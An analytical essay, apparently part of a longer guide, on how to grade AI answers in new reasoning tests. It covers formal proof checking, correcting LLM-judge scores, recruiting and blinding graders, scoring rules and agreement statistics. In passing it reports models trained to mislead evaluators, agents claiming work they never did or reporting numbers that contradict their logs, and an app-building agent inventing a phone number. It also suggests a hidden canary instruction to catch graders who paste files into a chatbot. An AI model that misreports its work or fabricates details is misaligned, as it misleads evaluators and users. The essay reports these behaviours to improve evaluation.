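OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 shows how useful proof checkers are when there are hundreds of proofs to check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes 722 papers on 372 open problems that the company's model had fully or partly solved. About 156 of the results (42%) came with complete Lean proofs. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. First Proof needed 30 referees and two days to check 39 short proofs, so checking hundreds of long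 ones would take specialists months.

Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original question. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed this for the October release. Jiang and colleagues list the usual translation errors: changing the objects under discussion, adding an assumption, omitting a case or weakening the conclusion.

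One example is the earlier question of whether plims with 2, 2 and 3 notches can all disappear. Suppose someone translates the rules into Lean but leaves out the second one, by which two equal plims each lose a notch. The total number of notches can then never change, so it is trivial to prove that the plims can't all disappear. Lean would accept the proof, and the answer would be right, but the proof would not deal with the difficulty, which is that the second rule reduces the total.

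Checking a formal statement is usually far less work than checking its proof. One of OpenAI's results is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is only nine lines. It uses the definition of the zeta function already in Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for a mistake or a trick.

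Test organisers can prevent most mismatches between a question and its formal statement before the test begins. They can write the formal statement themselves, have a specialist compare it with the question, and require every system to prove exactly that statement. The specialist then does one check per problem instead of one per answer. Organisers also need to scan the submitted files for extra axioms and for Lean's placeholder "sorry", which lets a file compile with a step missing.

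The first limitation is coverage, because Lean can check a proof only when someone has defined the objects in it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* notes that formalising research mathematics can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance. OpenAI's release suggests that this is changing quickly, but not yet for every field. An invented domain with a few short rules is easy to define, but a legal memo or a geological interpretation can't usefully be put into Lean. Requiring a formal proof also tests skill in writing Lean, so a system may fail even when it has found the right argument.

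Second, a valid proof may not be new. The systems that adapted Richard Schwartz's published proof in First Proof's Problem 2 could have passed a proof checker. Someone who knows the literature still has to judge whether a system reasoned its way to an idea or found it in a paper.

### A mixed procedure

For a test with 40 or 50 answers, experts should simply read everything. A judge can still help by listing possible faults, but the experts would have to grade most of the answers anyway to find out how reliable it was. With several hundred answers or more, it makes sense to divide the work:

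1. Run the proof checker on every answer that comes with a formal proof of the agreed statement. Experts then need to look at these only for originality and credit.
2. Have an LLM judge read each remaining answer, with the author's solution and the rubric. It should come from a company whose models are not in the test, and it should quote the passage behind every objection.
3. Sort the answers into those the judge passes and those it rejects.
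4. Draw a random sample from each pile. Experts grade it without seeing the judge's verdicts, which might influence them.
5. Let experts decide every answer that an important claim depends on, such as the first solution to a problem that no other system has solved.
6. Use the sample to correct the overall score, and publish the raw score next to the corrected one.

A language-model judge is better suited to sorting solutions into right and wrong than to awarding marks. In *RefGrader*, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably flagged incorrect solutions but was poor at assigning them partial credit. The judge also saves experts time when it quotes the passage it objects to, because confirming a specific error is often much faster than finding it.

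Someone should still read the answers that the judge rejects. In the Stanford study, about a quarter of the judge's objections matched nothing the referees had found. An over-strict judge could reject an answer like ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 in June, which used an approach the problem's contributors hadn't thought of.

### Correcting the score

The correction needs two numbers from the sample. *Sensitivity* is the share of sound answers that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of unsound answers that it rejects. Let p be the true share of sound answers and q the share that the judge passes. The judge passes some sound answers and, by mistake, some unsound ones, so

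q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms in p gives q = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity, and therefore

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out how to use it for LLM judges. Suppose a judge passes 60% of 1,000 proofs, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The corrected score is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.75, or about 53%. In whole proofs:

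| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 507 | 26 | 533 |
| Unsound | 93 | 374 | 467 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The size and direction of the error depend on how good the system is. This judge overstates true scores below 80% and understates those above it. A system that solved nothing would score 20%, and one that solved 10% would score 27.5%. On a hard test, where true scores are low, an uncorrected judge can make a very weak system seem reasonably good.

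The corrected score is also less certain than the raw one. If the experts' sample contained 100 sound and 100 unsound proofs, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 60%. The raw score's interval, 57% to 63%, is narrower but probably doesn't contain the true score. Lee and colleagues say about 200 expert-graded answers are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but in their example the corrected score is zero, so the interval can extend in only one direction.

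When the sample comes from the same test, a simpler method uses the two piles directly. Suppose the experts read 100 proofs from each and find that 84% of the passed ones and 7% of the rejected ones are sound. The estimate is 0.60 × 0.84 + 0.40 × 0.07, again about 53%, and its margin is about 5 points instead of 7. The Rogan–Gladen formula is more useful for applying a judge's error rates to answers that no expert has sampled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether pairs of points from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The researchers measured the judge's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 pairs, then corrected its results for 65,704 pairs.

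Carrying the rates over is safe only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both sets, which is doubtful when the second set is a new domain or the answers come from different systems. Suppose two systems each solve half the problems, but the second writes more convincing wrong proofs, so the judge's specificity is 0.80 for the first and 0.60 for the second. With a sensitivity of 0.95 for both, the raw scores are 57.5% and 67.5%. Correcting both with the judge's error rates on the first system gives 50% and 63%, which widens the second system's false lead from 10 points to 13.

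*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this kind of failure in real data. On a set of biology questions, the denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 when the judge Mistral Large graded one model and 0.09 when it graded another. A denominator of 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. In the worst case, a comparison that used the same judge error rates for different models ranked the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Experts should therefore grade a separate sample of each system's answers, and if the denominator is small for any system, the organisers need a better judge or more expert grading.

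No correction can help when a judge finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on AI agents that handle transactions. In one batch of conversations, the check flagged no defects, while people who read them confirmed 23. The correction formula then gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

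## Recruiting graders and telling them what to judge

Experts have to decide the cases that proof checkers and LLM judges can't, but a truly new domain has no experts. If somebody invented it last month, only that person knows it well. The lack of experts is a mild problem for a test like First Proof, whose questions are new but belong to established fields where specialists can follow a new argument, and a much worse one for an invented rule system.

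### Who can grade

The domain's author already knows the rules and needs no training, but an author with one solution in mind may be too quick to reject a different one. If the author grades alone and has misunderstood a consequence of the rules, nobody will notice the mistake. It is safer for the author to write the training material and answer questions about the rules while other people do the grading.

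First Proof gave its problem authors a limited role of this kind in June. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the problem authors suggested referees, and the editors relied partly on the problem authors' quick opinions when deciding whether a solution needed two referees or three. People may suggest colleagues who think as they do, so an organiser who copies this procedure should find at least one grader whom the problem authors didn't suggest.

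Specialists from a nearby field can learn the new domain before they grade. For the plims, a good choice would be someone who has taught competition mathematics, because the main skill is checking whether an argument covers every case. Training could take an afternoon, in which the graders learn the rules, solve two or three problems, mark some answers that the author has already marked, and discuss the differences. Solving the problems first shows them where the difficulty is. The main risk is that graders bring habits from their own field. A lawyer grading answers about an invented legal code may assume a principle that the code doesn't contain, so the practice answers should include one that makes this mistake.

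Organisers can also accept anyone who passes a test. Suppose candidates judge 12 answers with known verdicts, half of them sound, and need 10 right to qualify. Someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of passing. A grader who is right 90% of the time passes in 89% of cases, but one who is right only 70% of the time still passes in about 25%. Candidates should therefore also have to identify the flaw in each unsound answer, which makes the test much stricter without making it longer.

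A test like this is useful even for people with strong credentials, because a publication record doesn't show how well someone finds errors in other people's arguments. The most practical procedure for a new domain is to recruit from nearby fields, train everyone and keep those who pass.

### Conflicts of interest and pay

Anna Gilbert, who helped develop problems for First Proof's June round, compares the situation to drug companies sponsoring faculty or designing research trials. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, she also describes an "us vs them" feeling among the mathematicians and a junior colleague who was openly alarmed by what the models could do. Graders can therefore have conflicts of interest in either direction, since one with shares in an AI company may want its system to pass and one who fears for their profession may want every system to fail.

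First Proof barred its problem contributors from paid work for AI companies, and the same rule makes sense for graders. Organisers should also ask graders about shares, personal ties to the competing teams and rival work on the same problem. Keeping AI companies' money out of the grading can be harder. First Proof took unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, and used such donations to create problems and assess solutions, including modest research funding for each referee, but not to pay its board. Companies whose systems were being tested therefore helped to fund the referees. The referees didn't know which system had written which solution, so they could hardly favour a donor, but a donation might still make someone kinder to AI in general.

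Organisers can't remove graders' opinions about AI, but they can choose graders whose opinions differ. CRUX, a project that tests AI on open-ended work, did this with its own team. Its announcement, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, describes collaborators with a range of expectations about the future of AI.

Paying graders per answer rewards speed. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid reviewers $25 for each review of a research idea. Reviews took 32 minutes on average, but the shortest took five. Paying by the hour, up to a generous limit, removes the reason to hurry. A bonus for accuracy can also help if it rewards correct verdicts on sound answers as well as flaws found. A bonus for flaws alone would encourage graders to invent them.

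### Graders who quietly use AI

A tired grader may paste a proof into a chatbot and submit its output as their own judgment. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers had used a language model to complete a paid summarising task. Specialists with a reputation to protect may behave better, but the temptation has grown as models have improved.

Graders who secretly use a language model bring back the shared blind spots that expert graders are supposed to avoid. The model may also change what their reviews emphasise. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which reviews written by language models emphasised technical validity too much and novelty too little, compared with experts' reviews. In a test of unfamiliar reasoning, novelty is often the quality organisers most want graders to judge. Uploading a held-out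 problem to a model can also leak it.

Bringing the graders together for two days, as First Proof did, makes it harder for them to use AI secretly. If they work at home, organisers can hide an instruction in the file that tells a language model to include some odd phrase in its review. This catches only people who upload the whole file and don't edit the result. It may work better to allow AI for limited jobs, such as finding a cited paper, on an account that keeps a log. Graders should write down their own verdict before using it.

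### Blinding and its limits

First Proof used animal names to hide which system had written each solution, but a grader who has read three proofs by one system may recognise the fourth by its style. The system may favour certain phrases, for example, or use the same headings in every proof.

Si and colleagues dealt with this by having a language model rewrite every proposal, human or AI, in one style. One of the researchers then checked that the content of the human proposals hadn't changed. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI and human ideas apart were right half the time, no better than guessing. However, the AI proposals were longer, averaging 1,186 words to the human proposals' 902, which may have made them seem more thorough even if it didn't reveal who wrote them.

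Having a model rewrite proofs is too risky, because it may repair or create a gap in the argument while smoothing a sentence. Organisers should standardise only the layout. After grading, they can ask each grader to guess where every answer came from and publish how often the guesses were right.

The order of the answers matters because graders' standards drift. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight entries in an AI safety competition, seven of them in one long evening. Schipper's script for tracking the marks showed that the standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. This evidence comes from one judge and eight reports, but drift is easy to guard against. Each grader should get all the answers to a problem together, in a random order generated separately for that grader, so that no system always comes last. Graders can also mark their first answer again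 at the end to show whether they have become stricter or more lenient.

Organisers can measure how careful graders are by planting solutions with known flaws. They might take a sound human proof, break one step and place it among the real answers. If a grader passes two of five such proofs, someone else should check the other solutions that grader passed. Artificial errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so it is better to include some genuine failed proofs from an earlier round that the graders haven't seen. The set should also contain sound solutions that use an unusual method, because a grader who rejects everything unfamiliar would catch every planted flaw but also reject correct answers.

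The set should also include human answers, because graders who know that every answer comes from an AI system may look for the faults they expect from AI. Si and colleagues gave each reviewer at least one human idea and one AI idea, and never assigned reviewers ideas from their own institution.

### Convincing wrong answers

Developers train language models partly by having people compare answers, then adjusting the model to produce more of what they prefer. This can reward an answer for looking right, whether or not it is. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using evaluators who had only a few minutes for each answer. The training made the models better at convincing people, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming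 problems. The study shows that making answers more persuasive can make human grading worse, though its models are now old and a specialist with a whole day for one proof should do better than these evaluators did.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a newer benchmark made with scientists at US national laboratories, who each contributed an unpublished idea for following up their own work. Nine AI agents wrote 15 follow-up papers each. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its records. An expert who read only the papers could have missed many of these faults, because a made-up measurement can look plausible.

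Graders can protect themselves in several ways:

- Read the hardest step first. The contributor's advance statement says where it is, and failed proofs are often most detailed in the parts that nobody doubts.
- Look up every source that the argument depends on, and check that it contains the result.
- Try each general claim on the smallest cases. Someone who claims that plims with an even total can always disappear is refuted by 2, 2 and 2.
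- Put the answer away and explain its key step from memory. If this proves impossible, the grader was probably following the prose and not the argument.
- Compare any reported experiment or calculation with the system's log.

All of this takes time, so organisers must limit how much each person reads. First Proof's June referees had two days to review at most four solutions each. The competition that Schipper judged allowed 20 to 30 minutes per report, including written feedback, which is too little time to check a proof in an unfamiliar domain.

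### Writing the scale

A single overall mark hides the grader's separate judgments. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that a journal implicitly asks a mathematics referee five different questions and has never needed to separate them. Of the five, correctness is the hardest for referees to guarantee in a long proof, though the public believes refereeing guarantees it.

Graders should judge at least correctness, clarity and credit to sources separately, as First Proof began doing in October. Otherwise they may overrate a wrong proof because it is clear, or underrate a correct one because it is ugly. To judge clarity, they need a concrete question, such as whether they had to reconstruct any step to follow the argument. To judge credit, they can ask whether a reader could trace every borrowed idea to its source.

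The correctness scale needs a working rule wherever one mark turns into another. Suppose an answer gets 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is correct apart from a small gap, 0 if it is blank or openly incomplete, and −1 if it is wrong but presented as complete. Graders could use these questions:

| Boundary | Question for the grader |
|---|---|
| 1 or 0.5 | Does any claim or step need to change, apart from the wording? |
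| 0.5 or −1 | Would you accept another expert's repair without checking it? |
| 0 or −1 | Does the answer itself say which step is missing? |

The middle rule is the one First Proof used in June to separate minor from major revisions.

Rules that sound similar can produce opposite verdicts. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two grading policies. Suppose a proof states a difficult lemma and only sketches a plausible way to prove it. Under the policy for olympiad solutions, this is a substantial error because a necessary argument is missing. Under the policy for research solutions, it is minor unless somebody has found a specific reason why the sketch fails.

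The research policy resembles how experts read each other's work, but it is a poor choice for a novel domain. Graders must show that a step fails, and in a new domain they have no stock of known counterexamples to draw on. A system that replaces the hardest step with a confident sketch would often pass. The olympiad policy lets answers omit routine details that a competent reader can supply, but in a new domain there is no agreement on what is routine. The rubric should therefore list what an answer may take for granted. For the plims, an answer could assume ordinary arithmetic but would need to argue for any claim about what happens in a series of meetings.

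INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool* shows how specific such instructions can be. An AI proof may use a theorem that a grader can immediately find online, such as one with a Wikipedia article, but citing a non-existent or obscure source counts against the proof. If the model skips a step as trivial, the grader must assume that the model couldn't do it. The rule on sources would be too strict for research, where a specialist may rightly rely on an obscure paper.

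Extra score levels help only if graders can tell them apart. INSAIT allows 0 or 1 out of 7 for an incorrect proof and 6 or 7 for a correct one, so graders can't give a 4 to avoid deciding whether a proof is correct. *QEDBench* (2026), which covers university mathematics, uses 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. Organisers who want to give partial credit need a marking scheme, because Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues warn that experts award partial credit inconsistently without one. The scheme should list what an answer has to establish rather than the steps it has to take, or graders will penalise new approaches.

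Graders should also record where an argument fails. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), experts mark the first fatal error, which invalidates the whole proof whatever follows, and list recoverable errors separately. Organisers can then see whether two graders rejected a proof for the same reason. If their reasons differ, one of them may have misread it.

Finally, organisers have to decide how to combine the marks. If two referees give a proof 1 and a third gives it −1, the average is 0.33, so with a pass mark of 0.5 the proof fails because of one dissenter. That may be right, because the dissenter may be the only one who found a real error. An editor should ask the other two to check the objection before averaging the marks.

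### When a system should leave a blank

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and a blank scores 0. If a system has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k.

This is greater than zero, and so better than a blank, only when

p > k/(1 + k).

A system should answer only if it is more than 50% sure when k = 1, or more than 75% sure when k = 3. The old practice of deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer on four-option tests sets the threshold at 25%, so a blind guess scores zero on average.

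Organisers can also set the penalty from the minimum confidence they want. For a threshold of t, the penalty is k = t/(1 − t), so if they don't want to read any proof with less than an 80% chance of being right, a wrong one should lose 4 points. In First Proof's October round, Siege succeeded on three of the five problems it attempted, which is not far above the 50% success rate that makes answering worthwhile when a wrong proof loses a full point.

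The formula assumes that graders recognise every wrong answer. If they accept all the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, an answer passes with probability p + (1 − p)f, and this probability has to exceed k/(1 + k). With k = 1 and f = 0.2, the threshold for p falls from 50% to 37.5%. With the same k, if graders accept half of the wrong answers, a system gains by submitting everything, even when its answers are almost certainly wrong, so the penalty no longer discourages bluffing.

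A high penalty can also hide what a system can do. If a system has a 60% chance on each of ten problems and k is 3, it scores best by leaving them all blank, although it would solve about six. Organisers with enough graders can ask for an attempt at every problem and let the system mark which attempts should count. They then learn how much it can solve and how well it predicts which of its answers are right. Organisers have to tell the system and any human participants the scoring rule in advance.

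### Fields where experts disagree

Mathematicians nearly always come to agree on whether a proof is correct, but philosophers can agree on every step of the reasoning and still reject each other's conclusions.

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to also take an open box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so taking both always gives you $1,000 more. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, while those who take both get $11,000.

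*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) addresses this difficulty by separating capability questions, whose answers decision theorists of every school accept, from attitude questions, on which they disagree. "What does causal decision theory recommend here?" is a capability question, and "What should you do?" is an attitude question. The researchers found that more capable models tended to favour the evidential view. If they had marked the evidential answer as correct, this tendency would have looked like better reasoning. It doesn't show that the view is right, since the models may have picked it up from their training text. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may have changed, but the distinction between the two kinds of question is still useful.

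A rubric for any disputed field can likewise separate the questions graders should agree on from those they may not. For a business strategy, graders should agree on whether the plan fits the stated budget and answers the obvious objection, but they need not agree on whether the risk is worth taking. For the disputed questions, organisers should recruit graders from opposing schools and report each school's scores separately. Averaging them would hide the disagreement, since an essay that gets 9 from one school and 1 from the other has the same average as a dull essay that gets 5 from both.

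### Judging research ideas

The two best-known studies of expert judgement on AI research ideas show how far ratings of a plan can differ from ratings of the result. In the 2024 study, 49 natural language processing researchers each wrote a proposal on one of seven topics, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. A group of 79 researchers, including some of the proposal writers, then reviewed the ideas blind. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

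The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it around the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers agreed with each other only a little more often than chance. Their overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea and almost not at all with how feasible they thought it was.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an AI idea or a human one, without telling them which. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers then graded the papers blind.

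| Average score, out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. With only 43 projects, the human ideas' final advantage could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' larger fall in scores is statistically significant on all four measures. The scores fell partly because reviewers of the proposals had assumed the experiments would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if it led to significant improvements. Some AI proposals had also impressed reviewers with ambitious plans, such as having native speakers of many languages rate the output. The researchers replaced those ratings with automatic scoring to save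 money and time. Leaving out the six projects with such changes did not alter the result.

Organisers who can't carry out every plan can at least ask graders to score separately how valuable each plan would be if it worked and how likely it is to work. They should be cautious about enthusiasm for an untested idea. Gilbert recounts that a mathematician gave models several recent papers and asked for follow-up questions, one of which was, to everyone's surprise, good enough for a paper. The question may well be that good, but this judgement comes from the same early stage at which reviewers were too generous to the AI ideas.

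Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, and both studies covered only new ways of prompting language models. More recent tests judge the finished work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reported early results from a test in which AI agents had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent human paper, which the agents had not seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. A numerical target avoids arguments about taste, though the test covers just one technique so far.

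When there is no such target, Welleck's benchmark offers another way to limit disagreement. Each scientist wrote the conditions that a follow-up to their own work had to meet, and these became the rubric. None of the 135 papers met them all. A paper could meet every condition and still not be good, so experts would still need to compare the papers that pass in a test of more successful systems.

### CRUX and open-ended work

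Some work is too long and varied for any fixed rubric. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI on a few long, real tasks and having people closely study the records of its work. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a check that the user is human. CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) is their project to run such evaluations regularly.

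In the first CRUX experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, it had to write a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through Apple's review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on writing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

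Apple's approval was a verdict from outside the research team, but it didn't establish how well the agent had behaved. The log showed that the agent had invented a phone number for the review process. Graders of open-ended work therefore need the system's log as well as the finished product. Even then they may miss something, because the log of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing logs so that others can look for what the first readers missed.

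Grading is harder when people help the agent. Solving a login problem for it has little bearing on its reasoning, but suggesting a different approach may supply the ability being tested. The organisers should record every intervention when it happens, and someone who wasn't running the experiment should decide which kind of help it was. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that a few such runs aren't enough to rank models, since the same agent may do much better or worse on a second attempt.

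## How many problems and graders, and what the scores can show

Two graders who read the same 40 solutions will disagree about some of them. The more often they disagree, the more a system's score depends on who graded its solutions.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose the two graders' verdicts divide like this:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 14 | 4 |
| Grader A fails | 4 | 18 |

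*Raw agreement* is the share of solutions that get the same verdict from both graders, here 32 out of 40, or 80%. But graders who tossed coins would also agree about half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by working out how often the graders would agree if each gave the same number of passes at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Each grader passes 18 of the 40 solutions, or 45%. By chance alone, they would both pass 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of the solutions and both fail 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25%, so they would agree on 50.5%. They actually agree on 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.60. This means the graders achieved about 60% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

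Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all solutions fail. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) uses 435 AI-written proofs, of which experts passed 94. A grader who failed every proof without reading it would agree with the experts 78.4% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

Kappa can also mislead on such a test. Suppose two graders disagree on four of 40 solutions, with each grader passing two that the other fails. If they both pass 18 and both fail 18, kappa is 0.80. If they both pass two and both fail 34, kappa is only 0.44, although they disagree just as often. A low kappa on a hard test may mean only that few solutions passed, and comparing kappas from tests with very different pass rates is risky.

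It is best to publish the whole table. In the second case, it shows that each grader passed four solutions but only two of these were the same, whereas the graders nearly always agreed about failures. This casts doubt on the passes, which are the results people will quote.

The Brennan–Prediger version of kappa instead fixes the expected agreement at one divided by the number of possible verdicts, which gives a kappa of 0.80 in both cases. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used it in *Measuring what Matters* to check their review of 445 language-model benchmarks. Two reviewers each classified a sample of 46 papers, and their average kappa was 0.524, so even experts describing published papers often disagreed.

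Cohen's kappa needs the same two graders to judge every solution. *Krippendorff's alpha* works better when there are more than two graders, when different people grade different problems, or when some grades are missing. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were shuffled. In the first example, that is 1 − 0.20/0.501, again about 0.60. Alpha can also count a split between "reject" and "major revisions" as a smaller disagreement than one between "reject" and "essentially flawless".

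Measuring agreement in First Proof's June round requires alpha, because each problem had its own referees and each solution had two or three. The referees agreed on whether to pass 38 of the 39 solutions, which gives an alpha of roughly 0.95 for pass or fail. Alpha has the same weakness as kappa when nearly everything fails, and neither measures whether the graders are right, since two graders who both believe an invented citation will still agree.

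### Settling disagreements

Graders should record their verdicts and reasons before they discuss a solution. When verdicts differ, often one grader has missed an error that the other can point out in a few minutes. If they disagree about whether a step is valid, an editor can ask the grader who rejects it for a counterexample and the grader who accepts it for the missing argument.

Graders may also disagree about the standard. The same gap can receive opposite labels under the two policies in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, and rechecking the mathematics won't settle which policy applies. The editor has to decide, then apply that decision to every solution with a similar gap, including those the graders agreed on.

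The referees of ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 in June debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. As Abouzaid and colleagues report, the proof relied on a "fact" that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but agreed that proving it would take substantial work. The editors rejected the solution. Either verdict would have counted as a fail, so the disagreement didn't affect the score.

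If the two graders still disagree after discussion, the organisers can ask a third who hasn't seen the earlier verdicts. They should also send the third grader a few solutions the first two agreed on. This hides which solutions are in dispute and may catch errors that both graders missed.

Organisers should publish the graders' original verdicts alongside the final ones. After a discussion, nearly everyone agrees, sometimes because a junior grader has given way to a senior one, so only the original verdicts show how clear the cases were. They also let readers apply a different scoring rule. For example, if First Proof had required every referee to pass a solution, the UCLA harness would have scored four in June instead of five, because one of its referees on Problem 7 asked for major revisions. Readers can work this out because the organisers published the referees' reports. First Proof's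 *Third Batch* (2026) likewise links to the October reports.

### What ten problems show about one system

A score of seven out of ten is an estimate of how often the system would succeed on problems of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for that rate, by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The textbook interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly for small tests. The Wilson interval is more reliable. For a success rate p on n problems, with z = 1.96, it runs between

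[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

| Solved, of 10 | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 5 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% |
| 7 | 42% to 98% | 40% to 89% |
| 9 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |

For nine successes out of ten, the textbook method gives an upper limit above 100%, and for zero or ten it gives no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested methods of calculating intervals on simulated benchmarks whose true success rates they knew. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and updates on the results. For nine out of ten, the Bayesian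 interval is 59% to 98%, almost the same as Wilson's.

Scientific American converted ProofCouncil's "six or seven" out of ten in June into a "C–". The Wilson interval for six out of ten is 31% to 83%, or an F to a B on an American grading scale. A school grade also implies that the questions cover a known syllabus, which research mathematics doesn't have.

An interval also has to describe some population of problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an imaginary, infinite collection of similar ones. First Proof's organisers invited contributors, limited the length of the proofs and chose a balance of fields, places and apparent difficulty, so their problems were not a random sample of mathematics. At best, the interval describes the problems that the same procedure would produce if repeated.

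*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) takes the other approach and samples conjectures at random from recent papers, so the interval applies to a clearly defined population. However, published conjectures are not secret and have no known answers. Bean and colleagues found random sampling in only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and just 7.0% used no other sampling method.

The uncertainty is smaller if the question is only how the system would do on the same ten problems again. For the system described earlier, which always solves three problems, never solves another three and has a one-in-three chance on each of the other four, the standard deviation of the total is 0.94 problems. On ten fresh problems from a population with the same average success rate, it is 1.57. A repeat run measures only the uncertainty on the same problems.

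Questions from the same invented domain also provide less information than the same number of independent questions. If a system misunderstands the rules about plims, it will probably fail every question about them. With k questions per domain and a correlation r between answers in the same domain, n questions provide about as much information as n / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. Thirty questions in three domains of ten, with a correlation of 0.3, are therefore equivalent to about eight independent questions. Test designers should invent many small domains. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave reliable intervals at every test size.

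### Comparing two systems

ProofCouncil solved nine problems in First Proof's October round and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Their Wilson intervals overlap widely, but comparing the intervals ignores that both systems attempted the same problems. As with the matched pairs of familiar and unfamiliar problems, only the cases with one success and one failure count. An exact paired test calculates the probability that those cases would split at least as unevenly as they did if each were equally likely to favour either system. This probability is the p-value, which researchers conventionally want below 5%.

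ProofCouncil missed only one problem, so its lead of two must come from a split of 2–0 or 3–1. If two coins decide the matter, they fall the same way half the time, so p is 0.50 for 2–0. For 3–1 it is 0.63. The same calculation for the other systems gives:

| ProofCouncil (9) against | Possible splits | p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (7) | 2–0 or 3–1 | 0.50 or 0.63 |
| MerLean (4) | 5–0 or 6–1 | 0.06 or 0.13 |
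| Siege (3) | 6–0 or 7–1 | 0.03 or 0.07 |
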